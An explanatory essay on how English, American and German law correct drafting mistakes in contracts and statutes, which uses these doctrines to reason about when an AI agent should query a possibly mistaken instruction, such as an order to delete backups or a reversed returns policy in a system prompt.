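Judges remain reluctant to improve a contract when no one can point to an obvious mistake. Smith and Cheung (2026), in *Contracts in Practice*, describe a sale of land in which the buyer owed more if the authorities confirmed that a danger zone around old mineshafts "is reduced". The authorities said only that they did not object to caravans inside part of it. The trial judge thought this was close enough to what the parties wanted, but the Court of Appeal reversed him in 2025.

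### Repairing the backup order

A manager's order to "delete all backups newer than 30 days" is grammatical, and a computer can carry it out. Only a reader who knows the company's 30-day policy would see the error. English judges may use such background knowledge. In Maitland Chambers' *Westvilla Properties Ltd v Dow Properties Ltd* (2010), someone had left the plans out of a draft lease, and the court treated them as attached because the auction pack showed which plans the parties meant. An agent that has read the backup policy can therefore have strong grounds for thinking that the manager made a mistake, but it would have almost none if it had seen only her order. If the agent also knows that the recent backups contain malicious software, it is no longer clear that she made a mistake.

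Even if the agent were certain that the instruction contained a slip, it would still need to know how to correct it. The manager may have typed "newer" instead of "older", in which case she wants the old backups deleted. Or she may have been writing a reminder of the policy and typed "delete" instead of "keep", in which case she has not asked for any deletion. Both corrections fit the policy and change only one word. An agent that chose the first because it seemed more natural would be taking the risk that the majority refused to take in *Project Angel*, and it might be unable to restore the files.

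More background could settle the matter. Suppose the manager wrote an hour earlier that the disks were nearly full and the expired backups had to go. "Keep" then makes little sense. She may have meant "delete all backups older than 30 days" or "delete all backups except those newer than 30 days". As with the two rent formulas, the agent need not choose between them, because both versions delete the same files, apart from any backup exactly 30 days old. The agent can check this by listing the files each version would delete and comparing the lists.

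For a single job, the lists need to match only once. An order that the agent will repeat every night requires more care, because two versions can give the same result today but different results later. Corrections A and B, for example, would have given different results under a rule against falling rents once prices fell.

Sometimes the possible corrections agree only in part. If the order contains a slip, correcting it to either "older" or "keep" would spare the recent backups, so the agent has good reason to leave those alone but no comparable reason to delete the old ones.

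When the test fails, an agent should not do what a court does. In *Britvic*, the right correction was uncertain, so the judges enforced the wording as it stood, and the employer kept its power to set a lower rate. An agent that can still ask the manager which correction she meant has no reason to follow her instruction literally and delete last night's backup.

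## Scrivener's errors in statutes

American judges also correct drafting errors in statutes. *Textualism and the Problem of Scrivener's Error* (Ohlendorf, 2011) describes an 1876 Ohio law that transferred the work of local health boards to new police boards and declared the health boards' "officers" "hereby abolished". When lawyers challenged the law, the court read "officers" as "offices" with little discussion. Other courts have corrected references to the wrong subsection.

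*The Scrivener's Error* (Doerfler, 2016) describes the usual rule that a court may correct a scrivener's error in a statute only if the mistake is "absolutely clear". English judges apply much the same test to contracts, but a statute binds people who had no part in writing it, and only a legislature can change it.

### Misplaced quotation marks

In 1916 Congress allowed national banks in places with no more than 5,000 people to sell insurance. Seventy years later a federal regulator let a bank sell insurance nationwide from its branch in Banks, Oregon (population 489). Insurance agents' associations sued, arguing that the bank could sell only to local customers. The appeal judges asked whether the 1916 rule still existed at all. The official code of federal law had omitted it since 1952, with a note that Congress had repealed it in 1918.

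Whether the insurance rule was still law depended on which provision the 1916 Act had put it in. The Act amended a series of existing provisions and put the new wording of each in quotation marks. According to the quotation marks, the rule belonged to an older provision that limited banks' debts. Congress replaced that provision in 1918 with a version that had no insurance rule, so the rule would have disappeared. If the rule belonged to section 13 of the Federal Reserve Act, which Congress left alone in 1918, it was still law.

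Justice Souter, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court in *U.S. National Bank of Oregon* (1993), conceded that the punctuation pointed to repeal but found that all the other evidence pointed against it. The title of the 1916 Act mentioned only the Federal Reserve Act. The paragraph before the insurance rule, inside the same quotation marks, dealt with the Federal Reserve banks and used the words "this Act" in a way that made sense only in the Federal Reserve Act. Souter explained that the 1916 Act mentioned the debt provision because Section 13 had contained a passage amending it since 1913, and Congress had copied the passage when it restated the whole section. He concluded that someone unfamiliar with the law's design had put the quotation marks in the wrong place.

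Souter did not think the punctuated version was absurd. Congress could have chosen to amend the debt provision in the middle of the 1916 Act, and he said only that this was not the best reading of the Act as a whole. It probably helped that the correction changed little in practice, since regulators had kept applying the insurance rule and Congress had even amended it in 1982, apparently unaware that it might not exist.

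### "Not less than 7 days"

The Class Action Fairness Act of 2005 put judges in a harder position, because people had acted on the mistaken words. A class action is a lawsuit that one or more people bring on behalf of a larger group. The Act lets defendants move many such suits from state courts to federal ones. If a federal judge then sends the case back, or refuses to, the losing side may ask a court of appeals to review that decision, provided it applies "not less than 7 days after entry of the order".

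Taken literally, this makes the losing side wait a week to file and then sets no deadline. Time limits for appeals normally set the last day for filing. The same section also gives the court of appeals only 60 days to decide a case it accepts, which makes little sense if the parties can take as long as they like to file. The drafter almost certainly meant "not more than".

In *Amalgamated Transit Union v. Laidlaw Transit Services* (2006), a union and 15 transport workers had sued over meal and rest breaks, and a judge refused to return their case to a California court. The order was entered in the court's records on 5 October 2005. The workers filed a two-page notice of appeal on 11 October and a full petition for permission to appeal on 17 November. Three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, held that the law required a petition within seven court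 days, which exclude weekends and holidays. They were "troubled" that this meant replacing a word in the statute with its opposite, when both houses of Congress and the President had approved the original.

The judges made the correction but did not apply it to the workers, because that would have risked "serious unfairness". Instead, they treated the early notice and the late petition together as one valid petition, and the appeal went ahead.

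Six judges wanted the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. Judge Bybee, writing for them, said that the sentence was grammatical and that an ordinary reader could understand it. A court can find a rule illogical without showing that it contains a typing error. The panel had relied on a Senate report dated ten days after the President signed the Act. Bybee also asked what other words Congress could have used if it had wanted a seven-day wait. If an AI agent always read "newer" as "older", a manager whose recent backups were infected would likewise have no plain way to order their deletion.

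Bybee's weakest evidence was a list of other statutes in which Congress had used "not less than" without setting a deadline. Some sensibly use the phrase to make an official wait before deciding something. But two require a report to Congress "not less than" a certain number of days after a given date, and those look very much like the same mistake.

Two years later, the Seventh Circuit in Chicago faced the same question. Quinten Spivey had accused Vertrue, a marketing company, of charging customers' credit cards without permission, and a judge sent his case back to state court on 8 April 2008. Vertrue's lawyers knew that courts disagreed about the deadline, so they posted their petition on the seventh day, hoping to satisfy both readings. It arrived on the tenth day, which was one day late by the Ninth Circuit's way of counting.

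In *Spivey v. Vertrue, Inc.* (2008), Chief Judge Easterbrook accepted a petition that complied with the statute as enacted. He compared turning "less" into "more" to the changing commandments on the barn wall in *Animal Farm*. But he agreed that courts should also accept a petition filed in the first week, treating it as premature and keeping it on file until it can take effect. Litigants would then be safe whether they followed the statute's evident purpose or its words. He also pointed out that none of the other circuits had actually thrown out a petition that complied with the enacted text.

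He also did not think the literal wording allowed endless delay. Where a statute sets no last day, the general rules for appeals set a 30-day limit, so the mistake gave litigants at most 23 days more than the drafters expected. On that view, the workers' petition in *Laidlaw* would have been late even without the correction, though Bybee had assumed it was on time.

| Document | Days after the order | "Not less than 7 days", with Easterbrook's 30-day limit | "Not more than 7 days", in court days |
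|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' notice | 6 | Early, and the wrong kind of document | In time, but the wrong kind of document |
| Workers' petition | 43 | Late | Late |
| Vertrue's petition | 10 | In time | Late by one day |

The correction came from a routine change in how federal courts count deadlines. The courts were about to start including weekends in short deadlines, so in *Time-Computation Project*, a memorandum for the judiciary's rules committee, Huff and Struve (2008) listed the statutes that would need longer periods. They called "not less than" in the 2005 Act "clearly a drafting error" and proposed "not more than 10 days". The Act's seven days had excluded weekends, so they already spanned at least nine calendar days.

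Congress adopted that wording in the *Statutory Time-Periods Technical Amendments Act of 2009*, which took effect on 1 December, almost five years after the original Act. In the Congressional Record (2009), two members recommend the bill to the House, and one says that it "slightly alters" the deadlines in 28 provisions. Neither mentions that one of those deadlines had been backwards. The amendment supports the Ninth Circuit on the direction of the mistake, but it also changed "7" to "10", which no court could have done by correcting a slip.

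### The argument over "absolutely clear"

It may seem odd to require near certainty when a mistake is merely very likely. The argument for doing so has several steps:

1. A text becomes federal law only if both houses of Congress pass it and the President signs it, or if Congress overrides his veto.
2. Courts may apply that text but may not replace it.
3. When a mistake is absolutely clear, readers already understand what the text means, and correcting it leaves the law unchanged.
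4. When a mistake is less clear, Congress may have meant the words, and a court that "corrects" them may be putting its own law in place of Congress's.
5. Enforcing a slip is a lesser wrong, since the court has kept to its role and Congress can amend the text.

Doerfler objects that a court can rewrite a statute by finding an error that isn't there or by refusing to recognise one that is. The strict standard, which requires an error to be absolutely clear, protects only against the first. Suppose judges face 100 provisions, each 90 per cent likely to contain a slip. If they refuse every correction because none meets that standard, they will misread about 90 provisions, compared with about 10 if they correct them all.

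Doerfler's main example is *King v. Burwell* (2015). The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance reform, offered tax credits to people who bought insurance on an exchange "established by the State". In most states the federal government ran the exchange, so a literal reading would have denied the credits to millions of people and perhaps wrecked the reform. Doerfler thinks the phrase was probably a slip, though not an absolutely clear one. Six justices upheld the credits, in his view by accepting an implausible argument about what the text meant. If he is right, the strict standard did further harm by encouraging judges to correct a statute without admitting it.

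Textualists, who hold that the enacted text is the only source of law, had answered this before Doerfler wrote. Their answer concerns authority more than accuracy. A judge who could guess correctly nine times out of ten would still have no power to legislate the tenth time. Bybee said that Congress could not even validly authorize courts to correct provisions that seem illogical, because that would hand over its power to make law. He also raised the possibility that a member of Congress had made the change on purpose at the last moment. Legislation involves bargaining, and an odd word may be needed to win a vote.

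Some textualists, including Easterbrook, doubt that a legislature has intentions at all. One majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, so the result depends on the order of the votes. Ohlendorf, who defends textualism, disagrees, arguing that if such cycles discredit what Congress intended, they also discredit its choice of words.

The argument from authority has a similar weakness. If only the enacted words counted, the Ohio court should have tried to abolish the officers. Textualists do not want that result, so they must separate what a text conveys from the letters on the page, and then they are back to arguing about how clear a mistake must be. Their case is much stronger when the words as written form a workable rule that people have acted on, as they did with the appeal deadline but not in the Ohio case.

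A judge can also require less evidence to investigate a mistake than to correct one. In *Lamie v. United States Trustee* (2004), Justice Stevens thought a "plausible basis" for suspecting a scrivener's error obliged a court to look at the legislative history. A bankruptcy lawyers' association had pointed out the supposed error before the amendment passed, which made it harder to believe nobody had noticed it. Stevens agreed with the result the majority had reached by applying the words as written.

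### Instructions that bind many people

A system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model, applies to every conversation with a product's users. Suppose an online shop's system prompt tells its agent to accept returns requested "not less than 30 days after delivery". The developer meant "not more than". One customer asks about the policy on day 5, and the agent quotes the sentence, so she waits until day 40 to return her shoes. Another customer asks on day 10 to return a coat.

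Easterbrook's solution works well here. The agent can accept the coat because that is plainly what the policy is for, and accept the shoes because the customer did what the shop's agent told her. A customer who never heard the rule and asks for a refund on day 200 has neither argument, and the agent can refer him to the shop. Users often cannot see a system prompt, so the agent should find out whether anyone has relied on its wording before giving reliance much weight.

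The constitutional objection applies only partly to AI agents. A developer, unlike Congress on Bybee's account, can authorise an agent to correct obvious slips. But a customer did not write the policy, and his opinion that the developer "must have meant" something else deserves some suspicion when he stands to gain from it. The policy may also have several authors, and a clause that looks like a mistake to the agent may be one that the shop's lawyers insisted on.

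The developer can amend a prompt in minutes, so there is little reason to leave the agent guessing for long. Until the prompt is amended, many copies of the agent may be reading the same sentence, and some may correct it while others don't, much as the federal circuits disagreed about "less". If an agent reports the error, the developer can settle the point for every copy by amending the prompt.

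The U.S. Code (2022) prints errors as Congress enacted them, with the note "So in original". The section on class action appeals still contains a faulty cross-reference, and the copy on CustomsMobile has a footnote giving what it "probably should be". An agent could report an error in its instructions in a similar way, by quoting the sentence, proposing a correction and mentioning the customers the error has already affected.

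If the developer reads the report and keeps the wording, the agent has good evidence that the wording was deliberate. Silence is much weaker evidence. In a 2025 dispute over oil and gas equipment, a trial judge refused to correct a patent that referred to the wrong part of a device. The judge noted that the mistake appeared throughout the document and that the owner had never asked the patent office to fix it, according to Bradley's *When Courts Can Fix Patent Claim Errors* (2026). The appeal court reversed him, relying heavily on the fact that only one reading made sense of the patent's drawings and description, according to Morgan Lewis' *Federal Circuit Reinforces Standard for Judicial Correction of Patent Error* (2025). A system prompt can likewise repeat a mistake because someone copied and pasted it.

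When the developer replies, the new rule may differ from what the agent expected. The shop may choose 45 days instead of 30, just as Congress chose 10 instead of 7. The customer with the shoes should still get her refund, because she acted on the old wording before anyone changed it.

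## Reformation to match what was actually agreed

English judges cannot correct a contract by interpretation when it makes sense as written but records the wrong deal, because they disregard the negotiations when interpreting it. A court asked to reform the contract does consider them.

The American rule is section 155 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which Trans-Lex reproduces. It requires a shared mistake about the document's "contents or effect", which covers people who thought the document contained different words and people who knew the words but misunderstood their legal effect. A court may then reform the document at either party's request, unless this would unfairly affect third parties.

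English law divides the question into four elements, which Shaw-Mellors, in *Rectifying Rectification*, takes from a 2002 decision:

1. The parties shared an intention about a particular matter in the document, whether or not they had a binding agreement.
2. There was an "outward expression of accord", meaning that through their communications each understood the other to share that intention.
3. They still had the intention when they signed.
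4. By mistake, the document did not record it.

### Two deeds that did too much

The leading English case is *FSHC Group Holdings Ltd v GLAS Trust Corp Ltd* (2019). In 2012 the parent company of a group promised its lenders security over a shareholder loan, but by an oversight it never signed the assignment. Its lawyers noticed the gap in 2016. According to Gatehouse Law's *Rectification Rectified* (2019), they filled it by having the parent join two security agreements that other companies in the group had already signed. Those agreements supplied the missing security, but they also placed much heavier obligations on the parent. Nobody involved realised this before the parties signed the deeds on 18 November.

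The wording of the deeds showed no obvious error, so the best evidence of a mistake was what the parties had not discussed. Henry Carr J, the trial judge, observed that they had written to each other only about filling the gap. If they had meant to change the parent's obligations so drastically, they would have discussed it at length. He rectified the deeds to remove the extra obligations, and the Court of Appeal upheld his order.

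The appeal in *Chartbrook*, the dispute over the price of the Wandsworth flats, depended on whose view of the parties' intentions counts. The housebuilder, Persimmon, had asked for rectification in case it lost on interpretation. But the trial judge had found that Chartbrook really believed the contract gave it the larger sum, so the mistake was Persimmon's alone. Persimmon replied that the parties' actual beliefs didn't matter if a reasonable observer would have thought they had agreed on the smaller sum.

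Lord Hoffmann accepted this, although the court did not need to decide the point because Persimmon had already won. Courts judge a binding contract by how it would look to an observer, and he thought it would be anomalous to judge an earlier agreement by the parties' private beliefs merely because it was not binding.

Leggatt LJ, giving the Court of Appeal's judgment in *FSHC*, saw no anomaly in treating the two cases differently. When people have a binding contract to sign a document in certain terms, a court holds them to that contract and interprets it objectively, as it would any other. If they have only an understanding, there is no earlier contract to enforce, and the court intervenes because it would be unconscionable for one party to enforce terms that both understood neither wanted. That reason does not apply if one party did want the terms.

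In an earlier case, Leggatt had pointed out that an objective test could have odd results, because a party could obtain a version of the deal that he had never believed in, and the court could impose it on someone who had read the final contract correctly. Shaw-Mellors adds that the test would let hurried early letters prevail over a carefully drafted contract. Both objections seem right to the extent that rectification is meant to correct a mistake, since Hoffmann's test does not require the parties to have shared one.

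The UK Supreme Court endorsed Leggatt's approach in 2024, in a judgment he wrote with Lady Simler. Robert Stevens (2024) called this predictable but unfortunate in an email to other lawyers titled *RMT v Tyne and Wear Passenger Transport*. Gergen (2024) replied that an American court could reach the same result without reformation, because under the Restatement it interprets the parties' apparent agreement and not just the document.

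### Why matching thoughts are not enough

Suppose two parties privately want the same thing, never mention it, and sign a document with different terms. Both have made the same mistake, and their internal papers could in principle prove it. Leggatt would still refuse rectification, because contractual rights should rest on assent the parties have shown each other. He quoted an Australian judge who asked why it would be unjust to enforce the document when neither party had led the other to expect anything different.

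Some academics find this answer too forgiving. Shaw-Mellors quotes one who says the law should not condone "such two-faced behaviour", since a party would be enforcing terms that he knows he never intended. The disagreement may matter little in practice, because the accord can be tacit, resting on a well-understood business practice or on something so obvious that nobody bothered to say it. The lenders in *FSHC* never said that they wanted no additional obligations from the parent, but the parties assumed it in everything they wrote to each other.

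*Westfield Park Limited v Harworth Estates Investments Limited* (Asplin, 2025) shows how exactly a claim for reformation must match what the parties agreed. The case concerned a sale of land around two old mineshafts, in which the buyer owed more if a danger zone was "reduced". In emails, the buyer's solicitor first offered £10,000 for every caravan pitch that became usable inside the zone. The seller's solicitor instead proposed a price for each square metre "released" by the Coal Authority, and the buyer agreed. When the Authority allowed caravans but did not shrink the zone, the seller argued that both sides had intended the extra payment to be for permission for caravans.

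The trial judge doubted that rectification could have helped, because the final emails matched the contract. The offer of £10,000 a pitch would have suited the seller better, but the parties had replaced it before they signed. *Westfield Park v. Harworth Estates in the Court of Appeal* (2025), from St John's Buildings, the chambers of the buyer's barrister, reads the appeal decision as confirming that an outward accord is required, not merely useful as evidence. A court may not piece together a common intention from exchanges that never amounted to one.

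### Horsebeans

Reformation corrects a document that misstates what the parties agreed, but not a mistaken belief about the world. The classic example is *Frederick E Rose (London) Ltd v William H Pim Junior & Co Ltd* (1953), described in the case digest *Rectification*. Buyers in Egypt asked Rose, a firm of London merchants, for "feveroles". Rose did not know the word and asked Pim, whose representative said that feveroles were horsebeans. Rose therefore agreed to buy horsebeans, and both the written contract and the delivery matched that agreement. But feveroles are a particular kind of horsebean, and the beans delivered were another kind.

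Rose asked the court to replace "horsebeans" with "feveroles" so that it could claim damages from Pim. The Court of Appeal refused. Denning LJ said rectification concerned what people outwardly agreed, not their "inner minds". Hoffmann later relied on this remark for his objective test, though Leggatt explained that Denning had been writing when judges still thought rectification required an earlier contract.

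The refusal also makes sense on Leggatt's test. Both firms meant horsebeans in the ordinary sense and wrongly believed that any horsebean would satisfy the Egyptians. One could say that they also intended to deal in feveroles, since they thought the words meant the same, but they had not adopted "horsebeans" as a private name for feveroles.

Page's *Mistake In The Inducement As Basis For Reformation* gives a similar example from American law. Two neighbours who are mistaken about where their boundary lies sign a contract fixing it in the wrong place. A court cannot move the line in the contract to the true boundary, even if the neighbours would have agreed to that had they known where it was. The parties in *FSHC* also had a false belief, but it was about the legal effect of their deeds.

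An AI agent can face the same situation. Suppose a security firm wrongly tells a manager that her recent backups contain malicious software, and she orders her agent to delete all backups "newer than 30 days". If the agent has evidence that the firm is wrong, it should tell her before deleting anything. But she meant "newer", so the agent would have no basis for reading it as "older".

### When one side notices and says nothing

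Reformation is also available when only one party is mistaken, if the other knew of the mistake. The leading American decision is the Delaware Supreme Court's 2013 ruling in *Scion Breckenridge Managing Member, LLC v. ASB Allegiance Real Estate Fund*, reproduced on FindLaw. ASB invested for pension funds and supplied at least 99% of the capital for a series of student housing projects that Scion managed. Scion's main reward was a "promote", an extra share of the profits once the investors had earned a set return.

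In May 2007 ASB's negotiator emailed the terms for future deals. The terms for a project without borrowing were "20% over an 8%, and 35% over a 12%". Rob Bronstein, one of the two brothers who ran Scion, replied that he agreed. In their earlier ventures, the investors had always recovered their capital before Scion earned any promote.

An inexperienced lawyer at ASB's law firm left the 20% promote out of the next draft. Rob's brother Eric pointed this out, and she inserted it above the paragraph that returned the investors' capital instead of below it. Scion could now earn a promote on a project that lost money. Suppose the parties invest $100 million and sell the building a year later for $90 million:

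| Payment | Order the parties agreed | Order in the signed contract |
|---|---|---|
| 8% return on the investment | $8 million | $8 million |
| Stage at which Scion takes 20% | Not reached | $5 million, including $1 million for Scion |
| Return of capital | $82 million | $77 million |

This stage lasts until ASB has earned 12%. ASB made 99% of the investment, so it needs another $3.96 million to reach that return. It receives 79.2 cents of each dollar paid out at this stage, which is 99% of the 80% left after Scion's promote, so the stage uses up $5 million.

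The trial judge found that Eric saw the error and understood that it would benefit Scion. Four days after the faulty draft, he asked for a change to the misplaced paragraph but did not mention the error. ASB's lawyer then copied the error into two more contracts.

In 2010 Scion used its right to make ASB buy Scion's share of one project. The two companies had invested almost $47.8 million in the venture, which was by then worth $35.5 million. Scion had invested $479,000 of the total. It demanded $1.83 million, including a promote of about $1.5 million. Without the promote, it would have been due $347,792. A new manager at ASB replied within half an hour that he was confused. Rob sent him four reasons for the figure, and at trial admitted that virtually every statement in that email was false.

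The court required ASB to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it was mistaken and that Scion knew and said nothing. It rejected Scion's argument that ASB also had to show some kind of trickery. The May 2007 email was essential because it let the judge restore terms that both companies had accepted. Without it, he would have had only ASB's word for what the contract should have said. English law has a similar exception. Beale and Beale, in *Common Mistake Rectification*, describe it as covering a party who encourages or allows another to sign a document, knowing that the other intends something different.

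Scion also argued that ASB should be denied reformation because its president had not read the contracts carefully. The court relied on section 157 of the Restatement, under which carelessness bars relief only if it amounts to a failure to act in good faith and by reasonable standards of fair dealing. Almost anyone who seeks reformation could have found the error by reading more closely, so a stricter rule would make the remedy rarely available. ASB's president had also read the first contract in full and relied on his staff and lawyers to tell him about later changes.

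Delaware does not let someone rescind a contract on the ground that he failed to read it. This difference from reformation is easy to defend, because rescission would free a careless person from his bargain, while reformation holds him to the bargain he actually made.

ASB's clients had signed an amendment to one contract stating that the contract's other terms were "hereby ratified and confirmed". The court held that they had not approved the error by signing this either, because they did not know about it.

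### Limits on rewriting

Because reformation changes what people signed, courts restrict it. A judge may not use it to improve the deal. New York Appellate Digest's *Doctrine of Mutual Mistake Applied to Reform Note and Mortgage* (2016) quotes the rule that courts do not grant it to relieve "a hard or oppressive bargain". ASB's losses on student housing were therefore irrelevant to its claim, though they revealed the misplaced paragraph.

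Another limit protects people who had no part in the mistake. Section 155 mentions buyers in good faith, and Williston's *Reformation Of Mistake In Expression Of Contract* states the rule more broadly, allowing reformation only if it will not affect innocent parties. If a seller's deed mistakenly includes a neighbouring field and the buyer resells the land to someone who relied on the deed, a court will not simply take the field back from the new owner.

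People whose rights would change must also have a chance to object. In the UK Supreme Court's *National Union of Rail, Maritime and Transport Workers v Tyne and Wear* (2024), a metro operator had agreed with two unions to merge a bonus into basic pay. A tribunal held that the letter recording this agreement also raised the employees' shift allowances, which depended on basic pay. The operator said neither side had intended this and sued the unions for rectification.

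The letter was not legally binding, but the employees' contracts incorporated its terms, so the Supreme Court held that a court could in principle rectify the letter. Any mistake was in the letter, since the contracts were supposed to adopt whatever it said, and did. The claim failed because the employer had sued the wrong people. The order it sought would have cut the employees' pay entitlements without giving them a hearing.

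The employer was also too late to use the mistake against the employees who had already won in the tribunal. It could have raised the mistake as a defence there, so the court would not let it undo their victory. More generally, a court can refuse a claimant whose unreasonable delay has harmed the other side. Prompt action also matters in practice because, as the pensions lawyer Gordon says, evidence of what people intended becomes harder to obtain as time passes.

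### An accord between a person and an AI

Unlike a contract, a manager's order does not depend on her agent's agreement for its meaning. In *FSHC*, the Court of Appeal noted that if the parent had signed a one-sided assignment, a judge rectifying it would have looked only at what the parent intended. By the same reasoning, only the manager's intention determines whether her order contains a slip. But the agent cannot observe her intention, so it needs something she has said, approved or knowingly relied on, which she could have contradicted if it was wrong.

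A plan the manager has confirmed is the best evidence of what she meant. Suppose that on Monday the agent proposes to delete all backups older than 30 days and keep the rest, and she approves. On Thursday she writes "As agreed, delete all backups newer than 30 days". The words "as agreed" connect the order to the plan, much as the contracts in *Scion* were supposed to carry out the email of May 2007. Without those words, the case for correcting the order is weaker, because she may have changed her mind. If the security team discovered an infection on Wednesday, Monday's plan is weak evidence of what she wanted on Thursday.

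Her approval counts only for what she understood. If the agent buries "delete backups newer than 30 days" in a plan of 40 steps and she replies "fine", the agent should not treat her reply as proof that she meant it, particularly if it had noticed the conflict with the policy. ASB's clients had "ratified" a misplaced paragraph in a similar way. The agent should point out the doubtful line to her and say what would be lost.

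Earlier messages can show what the manager intended, even without a formal plan. If she wrote that morning that the expired backups had to be deleted, it doesn't matter that the agent never replied, because only her intention matters. A regular practice can also count. If she has ordered the deletion of expired backups every month for a year and received a list each time, she and the agent have something close to the tacit accord that English judges accept.

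A written policy is less direct evidence, because someone else may have written it and the manager may never have read it. It becomes much stronger evidence if she refers to it, for instance by writing "clear out the backups in line with the policy". Her order then incorporates the policy's terms, as the metro employees' contracts incorporated the unions' letter. If the policy mistakenly gives 3 days instead of 30, the slip is in the policy rather than her order. The agent should report the error to whoever is responsible for the policy, and meanwhile should not delete backups that other departments rely on.

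Suppose instead that the agent has no message, plan or policy to rely on, only its own judgment that managers who type "newer" in such orders nearly always mean "older". The judgment may be correct, but the manager has never seen it and has had no chance to say that this case is different. If the agent acts on it and she objects, the agent can show her only its own reasoning, which could have been just as fluent if the guess were wrong. Leggatt refused to base contractual rights on private intentions that happened to coincide, and an agent has even less reason to delete files based on a private prediction. The prediction is a good reason to ask her what she meant, and her answer would supply the missing evidence.

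A confirmed plan does not make it safe for the agent to carry out its corrected version of the order immediately. A court reforms a contract only after a hearing, and it can usually order money returned, but nobody can restore a deleted backup that had no copy. If the manager is available, the agent should quote Monday's plan beside Thursday's order and ask which she wants, while the plan is still easy to find and she remembers approving it.

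If she says "newer" was a slip, the agent should also ask her to correct any saved version of the order, such as a nightly job or a template. ASB's lawyer created two of the three faulty contracts by copying the first.

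## Shared meaning and error in civil-law systems

A judge reforms a contract by ordering a change to its text. A German judge can often reach the same result without changing the text, by holding that the words already mean what both parties took them to mean. This rule is called *falsa demonstratio non nocet* ("a false description does no harm"). German law belongs to the civil-law tradition of continental Europe, which is based on written codes and has roots in Roman law.

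### Whale meat under the wrong name

On 18 November 1916 a buyer agreed to buy about 214 barrels of "Haakjöringsköd", which were on their way to Hamburg aboard the steamer *Jessica*. The word is Norwegian for shark meat, which is what the barrels contained. But neither the buyer nor the seller knew Norwegian, and both believed the word meant whale meat.

Klein (2020) explains in *Der Haakjöringsköd-Fall und der Grundsatz falsa demonstratio non nocet* that the difference mattered because of the war. Food was short, and a central purchasing company in Berlin could seize supplies and set the price. Since 13 November it had been able to seize every kind of fish. Whales are mammals and were not on the list of goods it could seize, so whale meat was one of the few foods that merchants could still trade freely.

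The company seized the barrels in Hamburg and paid the buyer much less than they had cost him. He sued the seller for the difference, 47,515.90 marks. If the contract was for shark meat, the seller had delivered what he promised. In 1920 the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest ordinary court, treated the parties as if they had written "whale meat", so the seller had delivered the wrong goods and the buyer could recover his loss.

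Unlike the English merchants who really did mean horsebeans, the buyer and seller of the barrels picked the wrong word for what they meant.

According to Klein, German judges interpret a statement addressed to another person as follows:

1. If the recipient understood what the speaker meant, the statement has that meaning.
2. If he did not understand but would have done so with proper care, it still has the speaker's meaning.
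3. If he had no way of knowing, it means what a reasonable person in his position would have understood.

A reasonable person would have taken "Haakjöringsköd" to mean shark meat. But judges use the reasonable person's reading to protect a recipient who relied on the words, and nobody had relied on this word to mean shark meat.

The judgment reports no discussions before the sale, although some scholars think there must have been some. If there were none, the buyer and seller made the same mistake independently. English courts would not rectify a contract on the basis of that coincidence alone, but German judges will enforce the meaning the parties shared, reasoning that neither ends up with a deal he did not want.

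Some German writers also argue from sham contracts. If two people agree on a price of €500,000 for a house but write €300,000 in the deed to save tax, the written price is void and courts look to the hidden deal, which then usually fails because no notary recorded it. These writers reason that if the real deal still counts when the parties hide it on purpose, it should also count when they hide it by accident. Critics reply that people who set up a sham have told each other what they want. That reply has some force, but it shows only that the sham is easier to prove.

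Klein thinks genuine cases like the whale meat are very rare, and courts often cite the Latin rule when ordinary interpretation would do. In 2018, for example, a labour court considered a severance agreement that credited an employee with 244.80 days of saved leave, worth €72,968.53, but her account held 244.80 hours, worth €10,903.39. She lost her claim for the difference because the earlier letters had asked only for a proper settlement of the account and nobody had negotiated the balance.

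Another of Klein's examples is closer to an instruction, because one side wrote the text alone. A building authority ordered a circus troupe to remove its caravans from plot 262 and, in a second paragraph, to stop using plot 282. There was no plot 282 in the neighbourhood, and both paragraphs gave the same street address. The administrative court in Aachen held in 2019 that the wrong number was harmless, because the troupe could not have doubted which plot the authority meant.

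### Cancelling a mistaken declaration

If the recipient did not notice a slip and had no reason to, the words stand, but the person who made the slip may be able to cancel them. The German Civil Code, in an English translation from the Federal Ministry of Justice, sets out the conditions:

- **Section 119:** A person may avoid (cancel) a declaration if he was mistaken about its content or never meant to declare that content. It must be reasonable to assume that he would not have made it had he known the facts and judged them sensibly.
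- **Section 120:** The same applies if a messenger or a machine garbled the declaration on the way.
- **Section 121:** He must act without undue delay once he discovers the mistake, and he loses the right after ten years.
- **Section 122:** He must pay for the loss that the other party suffered by relying on the declaration, up to what a valid declaration would have been worth to that party. He owes nothing to someone who knew of the mistake or should have known.

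Suppose an office orders 100 boxes of paper when it means 10, and the supplier has no reason to suspect a slip. If the office avoids the order promptly, the law treats the contract as if it had never existed. A supplier that has spent €120 on a delivery van can claim the €120, but not the profit it expected on 100 boxes. Now suppose the supplier spent nothing, but relied on the office's order, which would have earned it €500, and turned away a customer whose order would have earned it €600. It can recover only €500 of the lost €600, because the mistake should not leave the supplier better off than a valid order would have.

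The office cannot use these sections to make the supplier sell it 10 boxes, because the supplier never agreed to that. According to the Max Planck Institute's encyclopedia entry on mistake, the general rule is that a court can cancel a contract because of a serious mistake but cannot create a new one without the mistake. Rectification is the exception. Broadly, civil-law systems let people out of mistaken contracts more readily than English law does, but make them pay compensation.

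Under the French Civil Code, an excusable mistake about the essential qualities of what a party is to provide makes a contract void (*The Law of Contract, the General Regime of Obligations*, translated by Cartwright, Fauvarque-Cosson and Whittaker). Judges must prefer the parties' common intention to the literal meaning of the contract's terms, but they may not interpret terms that are already clear.

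Under the United Nations convention on international sales (CISG), a statement means what the speaker intended if the other party knew or "could not have been unaware" of that intent. Otherwise, according to CISG-online's *Art. 8 CISG*, it means what a reasonable person of the same kind as the other party would have understood.

UNIDROIT's *Chapter 3*, part of a set of model rules for international contracts, lets a party avoid a contract for a serious mistake if, for example, the other party made the same mistake or has not yet relied on the contract. The other party can prevent this by promptly offering to perform the contract as the mistaken party understood it, so the paper supplier could keep the sale by delivering 10 boxes.

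### Three answers to the same order

The table applies three approaches separately to the office that wrote 100 and meant 10.

| Approach | The supplier also understood 10 | The supplier understood 100, with no reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the shared meaning | The contract is for 10 boxes from the start | There is no shared meaning, so the contract is for 100 |
| Cancel and compensate | There is no contract, and the office has to order again | There is no contract, and the office pays the supplier's wasted costs |
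| Rewrite on strong proof | The document says 100 until a judge changes it to 10 | The contract stays at 100, because only the office was mistaken |

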